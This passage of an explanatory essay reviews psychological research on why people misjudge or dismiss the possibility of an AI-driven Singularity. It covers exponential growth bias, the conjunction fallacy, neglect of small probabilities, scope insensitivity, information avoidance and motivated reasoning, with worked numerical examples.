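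Showing people more points along an exponential curve doesn't help them judge its growth, but showing them a falling series instead does, such as the area of land per person rather than population density. Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found a considerably smaller error with falling series, and about a quarter of those who worked from numbers gave the statistically correct answer. People have much less trouble with straight lines. When Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots, their answers were accurate and largely unbiased for linear trends.

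Pollution can't keep nearly tripling every year, and a participant who guessed 2,000 may have thought that somebody would act to stop it. Savings are a better test, because compound interest has no such limit over a working life. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011) reports an experiment in which most participants expected savings to grow in a straight line over 40 years. At 7 percent a year, £1,000 grows to about £15,000 in that time, while straight-line growth would give £3,800.

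Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast found the same error in three studies in the United States in late March 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading rapidly. People saw the growth in cases as roughly linear, and conservatives did so more than liberals. Warning people about the bias raised both their estimates of the growth and their support for social distancing, which shows that the bias can affect what people are willing to do about a problem. The effect of the warning is encouraging, since Wagenaar and Sagaria had found that explaining exponential growth to people didn't improve their guesses.

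To see how large the error could be for a technology, take some measure of AI performance that starts at 1 and doubles every four months. Three years contain nine such periods, so the measure reaches 2⁹, or 512. Someone who sees it rise from 1 to 2 in the first four months and expects the same gain every time will predict 10. He can update his forecast as he goes along and still be wrong:

| Time of forecast | Current value | Gain in the last four months | Straight-line forecast for the end of year 3 |
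|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 year | 8 | 4 | 32 |
| 2 years | 64 | 32 | 160 |

Each time, he is surprised and raises his forecast, but with a year to go it is still too low by a factor of more than three.

All of this assumes that the doubling continues, and it often doesn't. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, point out that most or all growth described as exponential has some limit, so a logistic curve, which starts out exponential and then levels off, may describe the long run better. Bacteria run out of food, for example, and epidemics run out of people to infect. If the measure in the example stops at 20, the man who predicted 10 is off by a factor of two, and the enthusiast who predicted 512 by a factor of about 26.

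Measured by ratio, the midpoint between the two forecasts, 10 and 512, is the square root of 5,120, or about 72, so the straight line was the better guess if the final value is below that. Six doublings give 64 and seven give 128, so the man who extends the line is closer if the doubling stops within two years, and the enthusiast is closer if it lasts four months longer. The early part of a logistic curve looks almost exactly like an exponential one, so they may not be able to tell from the first year's data which forecast to believe. They need to know what could stop the growth. For an intelligence explosion, that means asking how long k, the return on each round of improvement, stays above 1.

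Exponential growth bias alone would also only make a person expect less change or expect it later, and they could still listen to the argument. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that the bias makes scenarios of rapid AI progress feel unrealistic and so easier to dismiss, but they infer this from studies like the ones above.

### Distant events and finished people

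Time also affects how people picture an event. According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think more abstractly about things that are further away from them. Things can be distant in time, in space, or socially, as strangers are, and events that seem unlikely also count as distant. Someone who is going to study tomorrow may describe it as reading a textbook, but is more likely to describe studying a year from now as doing well at school.

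The Singularity seems distant in most of these ways at once. A person may therefore think of it as "technology transforming society", accept that description and forget about it, without asking what would happen at his own office on an ordinary day. Cheryl Wakslak and Trope found in 2009 that people gave events lower probabilities after exercises that put them in an abstract frame of mind. If that holds for technology, there could be a vicious circle in which people describe an event abstractly because it seems unlikely, and the abstract description makes it seem even less likely.

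That condition is very uncertain. Most of the experiments concern everyday plans and choices. Courtney Soderberg and colleagues pooled the experiments in 2015 and found that distance had a medium-sized effect on how abstractly people think. Psychologists have since questioned how much of the literature reflects publishing only the experiments that worked.

People also seem to underestimate how much they themselves will change. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson called this the "end of history illusion" in a 2013 paper based on more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked some participants how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others how much they expected them to change over the next ten. At every age, people predicted less change than people ten years older reported. In a smaller study, people said they would pay an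 average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

Critics of the method have pointed out that the 38-year-olds were relying on memory and may have exaggerated how different they used to be. Quoidbach and his colleagues tried to answer this by comparing their personality results with a survey that had followed its participants for about a decade, but they couldn't do the same for values and preferences.

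The other problem is statistical. Imagine a woman who rates her extraversion at 5 out of 7 and has an even chance of moving to 4 or to 6. Her best single prediction is 5, so she predicts no change, although she is certain to change by one point. A group of people like her would appear to be under an illusion even though they made the best forecasts they could. This objection is weaker for the concert tickets, where people were paying for a taste they might not keep.

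Even if the illusion is real, it is about people's own tastes and characters. The 2013 paper doesn't test whether people who expect to change little themselves also expect their civilisation to change little, and someone could easily expect to keep the same taste in music for life and still believe flying cars are coming.

### Futures that are too easy to picture

People may also make the opposite error, finding a future more likely than they should when it is told as a story with characters and a plot. In the standard demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared a great deal about discrimination and social justice as a student. They then asked 88 undergraduates to rank several statements about her by probability. Yudkowsky reports that 89 percent ranked "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement" above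 "Linda is a bank teller". The first statement can't be more probable than the second, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

Perhaps the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman ruled out that reading in another experiment by having people bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. The die would be rolled 20 times, and a player would win $25 if his chosen sequence turned up on successive rolls. Of 125 students, 65 percent chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. But the longer sequence is the shorter one with a green in front, so it can't turn up unless the shorter one does too. From any given starting roll, the shorter sequence has a chance of 2 in 243, and the longer one has only two thirds of that. The students apparently preferred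 the longer one because it had more green, like the die.

People commit the conjunction fallacy much less often when a researcher asks how many out of 100 women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers. The fallacy is real, but Yudkowsky's statement that it has survived every experimental test makes it sound more fixed than it is.

Professional forecasters also judge a detailed scenario more likely than one part of it. At a congress on forecasting in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. The first group gave a probability of about 0.14 percent and the second about 0.47 percent, although the second event can't happen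 without the first. The invasion gave the second group a story that explained the break. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing how professionals forecast the future, but its subject was diplomacy, not technology.

Adding details to a Singularity scenario makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. Suppose a writer describes the laboratory where the breakthrough happens, the month, the rival country that steals the software and the official who ignores the warning. If the story has seven such details and each has a 90 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance that they all come true is about 48 percent. Ninety percent is too high for most predictions this specific, and at 50 percent each, the chance is below 1 percent. The writer may still be right about the general direction, and many of these writers say that their details are only illustrations.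 But a reader who found the general claim hard to picture may come to believe the story for the wrong reason, because the details made it vivid.

Something like this seems to have happened with recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes from one organism into another. In the 1970s, scientists who worked on it raised possible dangers themselves, and at first people praised them for it. But as the speculation grew, more frightening scenarios got more publicity, and in many discussions people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

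Yudkowsky adds that detailed reassurances can mislead people in the same way. Suppose the man at dinner replies that AI won't get out of hand because companies will test their systems, governments will inspect them, progress will be slow enough for everyone to adapt, and somebody can always shut the AI down. Each added safeguard strengthens his case if any one of them would be enough, but weakens it if all four have to work, even though his sister-in-law may well find the longer list more reassuring.

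## How small probabilities with large consequences get treated as zero

Suppose a man thinks there is about one chance in a thousand that machines designing their own successors would end with everybody dead. He may well say "so basically no chance" and change the subject. People often round small probabilities down to zero, and it usually does no harm. But it can be a serious mistake if the consequences are large enough.

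### Expected value

To find the expected value of an action, you multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) compares a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 lives with the certainty of saving one. The gamble saves 100 lives on average, so it is the better choice under expected value theory.

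There are about eight billion people, so a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing them all amounts to eight million expected deaths. Someone who rounds that chance down to zero counts none of those deaths, and so would see no point in a policy that cut the risk by a tenth, even though it would save 800,000 lives in expectation.

In *Probability Neglect*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that individuals can sensibly treat a very small risk as zero, because they rarely have the information to make fine distinctions, but that governments shouldn't do the same. If 200 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, about 400 of them will die, and a regulator should care about that.

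Not everyone accepts expected value as the right rule. Some theories of rational choice give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes leads to the puzzle philosophers call Pascal's mugging. But one in a thousand, about the chance of tossing ten heads in a row, isn't tiny in that sense.

### Paying nothing or paying too much

Insurance is a good way to study how people treat small risks, because a researcher can compare what people pay with the expected loss. In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993) had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4. At most probabilities, the average bid was close to the expected loss. At 1 percent, where the expected loss is 4 cents, the bids split into two groups, with some people offering nothing and others much more than 4 cents.

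The researchers then raised the loss to $40 and saw a similar split, which lasted through 50 rounds. The participants may not have learned much from experience, because if each round carries a separate 1 percent chance of loss, about 60 percent of people will get through all 50 without losing anything.

*Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (2012) reports the same pattern with large sums and very small probabilities. When the probability was vague, fewer people refused to pay for protection and the rest offered more. Their worry affected what they would pay much more than how likely they thought the loss was, and making the vague probability a thousand times larger had almost no effect. Nobody can give an exact probability for an intelligence explosion, so the vague version is the closer analogy. It suggests that fewer people will treat the risk as zero than the experiments with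 exact odds imply.

*Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) suggests that people may refuse to protect themselves against any loss whose probability is below some threshold. In a study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, or one in four million, and 90 percent said they wouldn't wear a seat belt. But someone who makes two trips a day for 55 years takes about 40,000 trips, which together carry about a 1 percent risk of death.

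Kunreuther and Pauly's *Neglecting Disaster* (2004) offers a more charitable explanation. Finding out the probability of a rare event takes effort, and people may not bother unless they already expect the answer to matter. On this account, the man at dinner screens out the risk because he has decided that working out the number would take more time than it is worth, not because he has calculated that the risk is zero.

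### What brings a risk to mind

Sunstein is better known for describing the opposite error. He uses "probability neglect" for people's tendency, when their emotions are strong, to focus on how bad an outcome would be and forget how unlikely it is. His best evidence comes from an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20 or of getting a short, painful electric shock. These are the median answers:

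| | 1 percent chance | 99 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The price of avoiding the $20 loss roughly follows the probability, while the price of avoiding the shock hardly changes.

Sunstein's own experiment was less conclusive. He asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk caused by arsenic in drinking water. Raising the risk tenfold increased the average offer by 173 percent when he described the cancer plainly and by 81 percent when he described it gruesomely. The difference was in the direction he had predicted, but it wasn't statistically significant.

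When people ignore a risk or panic about it, its probability has little effect on their reaction. Sunstein calls the risks people ignore "off-screen" and the ones they worry about "on-screen", though the second kind may be only slightly more likely. A risk tends to come on-screen when people can picture the worst case and the picture frightens them. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, he recommends drawing people's attention to the worst case when they are neglecting a real danger. In studies he cites, people also became more concerned about a low-probability risk after discussing it, even when the discussion was mostly reassurance.

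People may ignore the Singularity because it is so hard to picture. The Terminator is easy to picture, but it makes people laugh, so it probably won't frighten them into paying attention. Someone who does become frightened may go from ignoring the risk to thinking about nothing else, without ever considering whether the chance is one in ten or one in ten thousand. This is a guess based on experiments about electric shocks and insurance, none of which studied risks from machines.

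### Dividing money between several dangers

People also make mistakes when they compare dangers. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) studied how people divide resources between several existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Humanity has to survive all of them, so if the risks are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

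Suppose there are two dangers, and we have a 0.9 chance of surviving one and a 0.5 chance of surviving the other. Our chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. We have enough money to add 0.05 to either number:

- If we spend it on the milder danger, the overall chance becomes 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475.
- If we spend it on the worse danger, the overall chance becomes 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495.

Adding 0.05 to our chance of surviving one danger raises our chance of surviving both by 0.05 times our chance of surviving the other. Other things being equal, then, the money should go to the danger we are least likely to survive. If the two chances are 4 percent and 40 percent, raising the 4 to 9 does more good than raising the 40 to 80, because the first gives us a 3.6 percent chance of surviving both (9 percent of 40 percent) and the second gives us only 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

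The 2,072 participants properly accounted for how much each risk would respond to spending, but they gave too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival. They still did this when the researchers reworded the problem to emphasise survival.

This error differs from rounding a small probability to zero, and it matters mainly to people who think a danger is likely to kill us. If our chance of surviving one danger is 0.999 and our chance of surviving another is 0.9, the same improvement is worth only about 11 percent more when it goes to the worse danger. Someone who gives AI a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing everyone therefore can't use the result to argue for spending more on AI risk. If anything, it favours spending on a greater danger.

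### Large numbers of deaths

Even if the man at dinner does the multiplication and gets eight million deaths, the number may not move him much. How much people care about a problem tends to depend little on its size, which psychologists call scope insensitivity. Yudkowsky describes a study in which researchers asked three groups how much extra tax they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

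Kahneman and his colleagues think people imagine one exhausted bird with oil on its feathers and put a price on how that makes them feel. Others think people are paying for the warm glow of giving, or have a fixed amount in mind for "the environment" whatever the question is. Nobody was going to pay $8,000 for birds, but the group asked about 2,000 birds could have offered much less than $80.

The same thing happens with human deaths. When researchers made the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600 times larger, people offered only about four times as much to remove it. Some evidence suggests that our feelings about deaths follow a roughly logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in deaths adds the same amount of concern. On that scale, eight billion deaths would feel only about two and a half times as bad as eight thousand.

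In 2008 Yudkowsky went further and claimed that people think about extinction in a separate mode from the one they use for ordinary deaths. If he is right, we would expect people to see extinction as different in kind from a very large disaster, and to feel little of what they usually feel about people dying.

*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reports a survey in which 78 percent of 183 Americans said human extinction would be bad. On average, respondents felt strongly that somebody needs to prevent it. The researchers then used a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everybody ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers asked those people which gap was larger, the one between no deaths and 80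 percent or the one between 80 percent and 100.

Parfit thought that the gap between 80 and 100 percent was larger, because only extinction destroys the whole future. Most people disagreed with him until the researchers changed the question. The table shows the percentage who agreed with Parfit:

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 23 | 19 |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44 | 35 |
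| People become sterile instead of dying | 47 | 29 |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50 | 39 |
| Survivors' descendants will have a wonderful future | 77 | 67 |

All of the differences from the original version were statistically significant except the one for sterility in the United States.

These answers mostly count against Yudkowsky. If you only count deaths, the gap between no deaths and 80 percent is 6.4 billion and the gap between 80 percent and everyone is 1.6 billion, so treating extinction as a very large ordinary disaster leads to the common answer. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and forget about the future. But putting the catastrophes side by side may have encouraged people to count deaths, and someone who hears about extinction in conversation has nothing to compare it with.

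A minority may fit his description better. In the American surveys by Coleman and colleagues, about a quarter of people said that extinction within a hundred years would be neither good nor bad, and 6 or 7 percent said it would be good. Far fewer people would probably give those answers about a plane crash.

### Do people really say zero?

When researchers ask people for the probability of human extinction, most give a number above zero. In surveys by Coleman and colleagues, the median American participant put it at 5 percent for the next hundred years, and the median Chinese participant put it at 15 percent for this century. About three quarters of each sample said 1 percent or more. The surveys used fairly small online samples and asked about extinction from any cause. The wording of the question also affects the answers. In an earlier survey that asked people when they expected extinction,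 only about 3 percent gave a date within a hundred years.

A 5 percent chance of extinction, in a world of eight billion people, amounts to 400 million expected deaths. Yet when Americans ranked eight problems for society to work on, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The median American said extinction would have to be 30 percent likely before preventing it deserved to be the very highest priority, and the median Chinese participant said 40 percent.

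The researchers tried two ways of changing this. In the first experiment, some participants said how likely the death of a city of a million people would have to be for preventing it to become the top priority, then answered the same question about all of humanity. The comparison lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 percent to 9.5 percent, but it didn't make people put extinction any further ahead of other problems.

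In the other experiment, people spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to calculate expected values, and most passed a test on it. Their priorities didn't change either, but their median estimate of the chance of extinction fell from 12 percent to 5 percent.

People will state a probability well above zero and then choose almost as if it were zero. This isn't necessarily irrational, since they may think that current suffering comes first, or doubt that more money would reduce the risk by much, even though 92 percent of one sample agreed that humanity could do something to reduce it. Their stated priorities also depend on how researchers ask. In the survey by Schubert and colleagues, respondents on average rated funding work to prevent extinction as more important than funding areas such as education and health care.

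### Why institutions neglect rare disasters

Governments employ people to think about risks that individuals ignore, but they may also neglect the rarest ones. *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts these rare risks with the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource such as a fishery. Fishers can see their catches shrink and learn to cooperate before the fish are gone. People have no such experience of a catastrophe that has never happened, and nobody would be left to learn from one that killed everyone.

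Wiener, a legal scholar, blames the neglect of unlikely catastrophes on three things in particular. People have no memories of such an event, so it doesn't seem likely. They become numb to very large numbers of victims. And the law can't do much to deter anyone from causing a disaster so large that they couldn't pay for the damage or nobody would be left to sue them.

The way institutions reward people probably makes this worse. Yudkowsky gives the example of an investment with a 98 percent chance of earning $10 and a 2 percent chance of losing $1,000. It loses $10.20 on average, but a trader has a better than even chance of making money on it 30 times in a row, and may collect several bonuses before the loss. When an official spends money to prevent a disaster, the cost shows up in the budget, but if nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the money made any difference.

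The public often worries more than experts do about familiar dangers, but Wiener expects the reverse for rare catastrophes. The evidence from Coleman and colleagues only partly supports this. They cite a 2023 report by Ezra Karger and colleagues in which 80 experts on extinction gave it a median probability of 6 percent this century, barely above the American public's 5 percent. The two groups disagree more about how to respond to such a risk. Many experts would make preventing extinction the top priority at a much lower probability than the public would.

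Wiener thinks the inability to learn from experience is the best argument for acting in advance. He also warns that precautions can create new dangers. For example, a rule that slowed AI research might delay a medicine.

### Is the Singularity improbable?

All of this assumes that the probability is small. Nielsen (2011), in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, checked the assumption by breaking Vinge's version into steps. Nielsen, a physicist and writer, called the arrival of human-level machine intelligence within a hundred years A, its rapid improvement of itself far beyond human intelligence B, and a transformation that makes the world unrecognisable C. Each step requires the one before it, so

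p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen didn't try to find the right values. He asked which values a reasonable person could defend, given how little anyone understood about intelligence, and gave one range for strong sceptics and enthusiasts and another for people with more moderate views:

| Step | Widest reasonable range | Moderate range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
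| B given A | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| C given B | 0.2 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.8 |
| All three | 0.002 to 0.73 | 0.01 to 0.51 |

Nielsen estimates that even the firmest reasonable sceptic gives the Singularity a chance of one in 500, and that a moderate person gives it at least 1 percent. He would find it hard to take seriously anyone who gave only a 1 percent chance to our building computers of at least human intelligence within 100 years, since that would take a deep insight into how thought works that he believed nobody had. He also notes that people are usually overconfident. In a 1960 experiment, people who said they were completely certain how to spell a word were right only 80 percent of the time.

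This method is weak because its answer depends on the number of steps. If a sceptic split the same story into six steps and gave each a probability of 0.1 to 0.9, the range would run from one in a million to 53 percent, although nobody had learned anything new about AI. AI has also advanced a lot since 2011, when Nielsen gave his figures, so the low end of his range for A now looks much harder to defend, though that progress is weaker evidence about B and C.

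C isn't necessarily a disaster, either. People who ask for "the probability of the Singularity" may mean an intelligence explosion, a catastrophe, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. These can have very different probabilities. Karger's experts gave a 6 percent probability to extinction from any cause, which isn't any of the three. Chalmers thought human-level AI before 2100 was somewhat more likely than not, but that doesn't give us a probability of catastrophe.

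Suppose the man's sister-in-law thinks there is a 60 percent chance of AGI this century, and a 30 percent chance of an intelligence explosion if AGI arrives. That makes the explosion 18 percent likely. If she thinks an explosion would have a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, the chance that everyone dies this way is 1.8 percent. If she also thinks AGI would have a 2 percent chance of killing everyone in the 42 percent of cases where it arrives without an explosion, that adds about 0.8 percent. The total is roughly 2.6 percent, or about 210 million expected deaths.

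These numbers are invented, and forecasters who have studied the question closely still disagree, as one adversarial collaboration between them showed. But the numbers illustrate how the two people at dinner can misunderstand each other. When she says that AGI is more likely than not, he hears that everyone will probably die. He says that the chance is tiny, which may be fair for catastrophe but not for AGI. If she then replies that even one chance in a thousand would be worth worrying about, her arithmetic is right, but her own estimate is about 26 times higher.

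## Avoiding the subject because of what it would mean

The man's wife has listened to the whole conversation. She doesn't find the claim absurd or the chance negligible. A week later her sister sends her a long article about machines that design their own successors, and she never opens it because she suspects it would upset her. This is motivated avoidance, which means staying away from a subject because knowing more about it would be unpleasant or have unwanted consequences.

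### Refusing free information

In traditional economics, free information can't make a person worse off unless other people react to her having it, because she can always ignore it. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews a large body of evidence that people turn it down anyway. The paper counts someone as actively avoiding information only if she knows it is available and would refuse it even if getting it took no money or time. A busy person who skips a long article to save time isn't avoiding it in this sense.

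Some people will pay not to know. In one experiment, participants could find out whether they carried either of two herpes viruses. Five percent gave up $10 to avoid the result for type 1, and 16 percent did so for type 2, which most of them considered more serious. But people also miss results for more ordinary reasons. In a survey of people at high risk of HIV, 18 percent of those who had taken a test never went back for the result. Only 23 percent of those who didn't go back, or about 4 percent of everyone who took the test, said they were afraid of the result.

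People can also receive the information but pay as little attention to it as possible. In a 1967 experiment, smokers and nonsmokers listened to speeches through static, which they could clear by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers were keener to clear the static from a speech that denied a link between smoking and cancer than from one that supported it, while nonsmokers did the opposite.

### A simple model

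Golman and colleagues point out that the choice to look at information can affect a person twice. It changes how she feels, and it may change what she does later. This gives us a rough rule for the wife and her unread article. Let D be the distress of knowing what the article says, p the probability that reading it would change what she does, and V the value of that change. She avoids the article when

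D > p × V

Suppose reading would cause her 8 units of distress, and a change of plan, perhaps about her savings or her daughter's degree, would be worth 50. If there is a 10 percent chance that reading leads to the change, the expected gain is 5, less than the distress, so she doesn't read. At 30 percent, the expected gain is 15 and she reads. The expected gain equals the distress when the chance is 8/50, or 16 percent.

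We can also use the rule to distinguish avoidance from a shortage of time. If p is 20 percent, the expected gain is 10. The distress of reading the article counts for 8 and the lost evening for, say, another 3, so she leaves it alone. She would still read a one-page summary with the same information. If p were 10 percent, she would refuse the summary too, because the distress alone would outweigh the expected gain of 5.

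A more frightening article may be easier to avoid. If the scenario were twice as bad, D would perhaps rise to 16. V might not rise at all, because one person can't do twice as much about a catastrophe that is twice as large. She would then read the article only if she had at least a 32 percent chance of acting on it. Golman and colleagues describe a similar result in an economic model by Botond Kőszegi, where patients are less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible illness is more serious.

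The model leaves out curiosity and the possibility that the article would reassure her. She may also overestimate D. According to Golman and colleagues, knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. If the real distress would be only 4 units, she ought to read the article even at 10 percent.

### Investors who look away

The best measurements of this behaviour come from studies of investors. *Financial Attention* (Sicherman, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2015) tracked how often American investors logged in to their accounts in 2007 and 2008. It found that logins fell by 9.5 percent after the stock market declined, a pattern economists call the ostrich effect.

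Investors' tendency to check their accounts less often after the market falls is hard to explain as ordinary prudence, since bargain hunters should look more often when prices drop. Investors who held only bonds did look more often when the stock market was down, presumably because the news wasn't bad for them. People who avoided looking after falls in 2007 also tended to do so in 2008, so the habit may be a fairly stable trait. The effect is modest, with about 90 logins after a fall for every 100 after a rise, and Sicherman and colleagues mention a much smaller study with mixed results.

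Investors also avoid thinking about bad news they already know. In *Attention Utility*, Quispe-Torreblanca, Gathergood and colleagues (2024) emailed investors a summary of how one of their shares had done over six months, then offered to pay them for answering questions about it. Investors were 20.8 percent more likely to answer if the share had gained than if it had lost. In a second experiment, doubling the payment had less effect than whether the share had gained. The investors' situation seems closer to the wife's, since she has heard her sister's argument and knows roughly what is in the article.

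Avoiding bad news can do some good. Sicherman and colleagues found that investors who checked their accounts less when the market was down also traded less at those times, which may have kept some of them from selling in a panic.

### Feeling unable to do anything

A person who feels helpless sets p close to zero, and in the model she then avoids anything that would cause her even slight distress. Medical studies support this quite well. In one that Golman and colleagues describe, 33 to 47 percent of people were willing to take a test for an untreatable genetic condition, and 80 to 93 percent for a treatable one. Neither the accuracy of the test nor how common the condition was made any difference. In a separate survey, 39 percent of respondents said they would rather not know their chance of getting cancer, and people who thought they could do little to prevent it were more likely to say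 so.

A test is also less useful when there is no treatment, so some people might turn it down without being afraid of the result. But another study found that people who expected a bad result to devastate them were less willing to learn it, except when they thought they could do something about the risk.

A listener who asks "And what am I supposed to do about it?" may find the message silly in Sandberg's practical sense, or may be frightened by it and see no way to help. Most people in one of the samples Coleman and colleagues surveyed thought humanity could reduce the risk of extinction, but that doesn't show how many thought they personally could.

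For *Risk Denial in the Age of AI* (2026), Meier, Fragnière and Dubosson asked 13 people about the dangers of AI and found that they often felt powerless and regarded its rise as inevitable. These findings fit only loosely with the idea that people avoid the subject because of what it would mean. The study had no control group, the interviewers deliberately used frightening scenarios, and the main scenario was a cyberattack that disrupted daily life, not superintelligence.

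### Reasoning towards a preferred conclusion

Even if the wife opens the article, she can still protect herself by the way she reads it. Psychologists call this motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes between wanting to reach an accurate conclusion and wanting to reach a particular one. Wanting accuracy makes people think harder and reduces several common biases. Someone who wants a particular conclusion searches her memory for facts and rules that support it, without noticing that she would have remembered different ones if she had wanted a different answer.

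But people can't believe whatever they like. Kunda argues that they draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that strong arguments often force them to accept an unwelcome one. The Singularity leaves a lot of room for building cases, because nobody can calculate k, the return on each round of improvement. A reader who wants the world to stay as it is can find respectable reasons to put k below 1. (One who longs for a transformation can find reasons to put it above 1.)

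In the 1970s, critics of experiments on motivated reasoning objected that people might draw flattering conclusions simply because those conclusions seemed likelier, given what they already believed. An experiment on legal negotiation answers this objection well. The researchers assigned people to argue for the plaintiff or the defendant, and paid them for correctly predicting the judge's decision. Some learned their role before reading the case and others afterwards. Those who learned their role first made much more biased predictions, although everyone had read the same papers.

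Motivated reasoning is hard to distinguish from a considered rejection, because in both cases the reader examines the argument and can say which premise she doubts. Scientific knowledge may not prevent motivated reasoning. Golman and colleagues cite a study of opinions on climate change in which people with the highest scientific literacy were the most polarised. It may help to decide to be accurate before reading the argument. In experiments that Kunda reviews, telling people that they would have to justify their judgements reduced bias only if they were told before they saw the evidence.

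### Fear of death

The article may distress the wife because it reminds her that she is going to die. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed terror management theory in the 1980s, drawing on the anthropologist Ernest Becker's book *The Denial of Death*. According to the theory, people cope with knowing they will die by holding on to a cultural worldview that makes their lives seem meaningful and lasting. A reminder of death should therefore make them defend that worldview more strongly. A prediction that machines will replace humanity both reminds people of death and threatens the worldview that comforts them, so the theory would explain a hostile reaction.

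The evidence is much weaker than it once looked. In the usual experiment, Americans write about either their own death or something neutral, such as watching television, and then rate two essay writers, one who praises the United States and one who criticises it. Writing about death is supposed to widen the gap between the two ratings. An analysis that pooled published experiments on reminders of death found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is large.

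The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* project repeated a classic experiment of this kind from 1994 in 21 laboratories, with 2,220 participants. To test whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise, some laboratories followed a procedure that the organisers had developed with the original researchers, while others designed their own. Neither group found the effect. The average effect across all the laboratories was 0.07 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

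The theory's defenders disputed how the organisers had analysed the data. Bayesian Spectacles' *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4* describes a reanalysis using many combinations of assumptions and rules for including participants, most of which gave evidence against the effect. Even so, a long-standing critic of the theory still thinks the effect is real, and says his own laboratory has found it more than a dozen times.

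A more basic part of the theory has better support. *Registered Replication Report*, a 2025 study by 22 laboratories with 3,447 participants, found that reminders of death bring death-related thoughts to mind. But the effect was stronger immediately than after a delay, whereas in the usual version of the theory, people push such thoughts away at first and the thoughts return later. So a story about machines killing everyone probably makes people think about dying, but there isn't much good evidence that they then reject the story to defend their view of the world.

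Fear of death could also make people more receptive. Kurzweil thinks technology will let people live indefinitely, which ought to attract anyone who is terrified of dying.

### Dislike of the remedy

People may also doubt that a problem exists because they dislike the proposed solution. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay named this "solution aversion" in a 2014 paper. In one experiment, Americans read a statement about how much temperatures would rise this century, together with a policy for dealing with it. When the policy was government regulation, 22 percent of Republicans agreed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When it relied on the free market, 55 percent did. The policy made no real difference to Democrats' answers.

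Democrats probably didn't object to either policy. In another experiment, people who favoured gun control played down how common violent break-ins were when the proposed solution was looser gun laws. The effect can therefore occur on either side of politics.

If the sister-in-law follows her prediction about AI with a call for government licences, an international treaty or a halt to research, a listener who distrusts governments may find the prediction less plausible. He may be right that the treaty is a bad idea, but that doesn't affect whether improvements to AI compound. Campbell and Kay's participants all read the claim before they judged it, so the experiments measured belief and can't show who refuses to listen.

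People may also avoid a subject because learning about it could oblige them to act. Golman and colleagues give the example of prosperous people who keep away from poor neighbourhoods, where they might feel guilty and have to give money. Someone who took the Singularity seriously might likewise feel obliged to change jobs or give up some savings, and can avoid that obligation by never looking into it.

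### Attachment to the present order

The listener may also want to believe that his society is basically sound. In 1994, John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji proposed that people are motivated to defend existing social, economic and political arrangements, even ones that don't benefit them, which they called system justification. Irina Feygina, Jost and Rachel Goldsmith found in 2010 that Americans who justified the system more strongly were also more likely to deny environmental problems. These people became more willing to support protecting the environment when the researchers described it as patriotic and as a way to preserve the American way of life.

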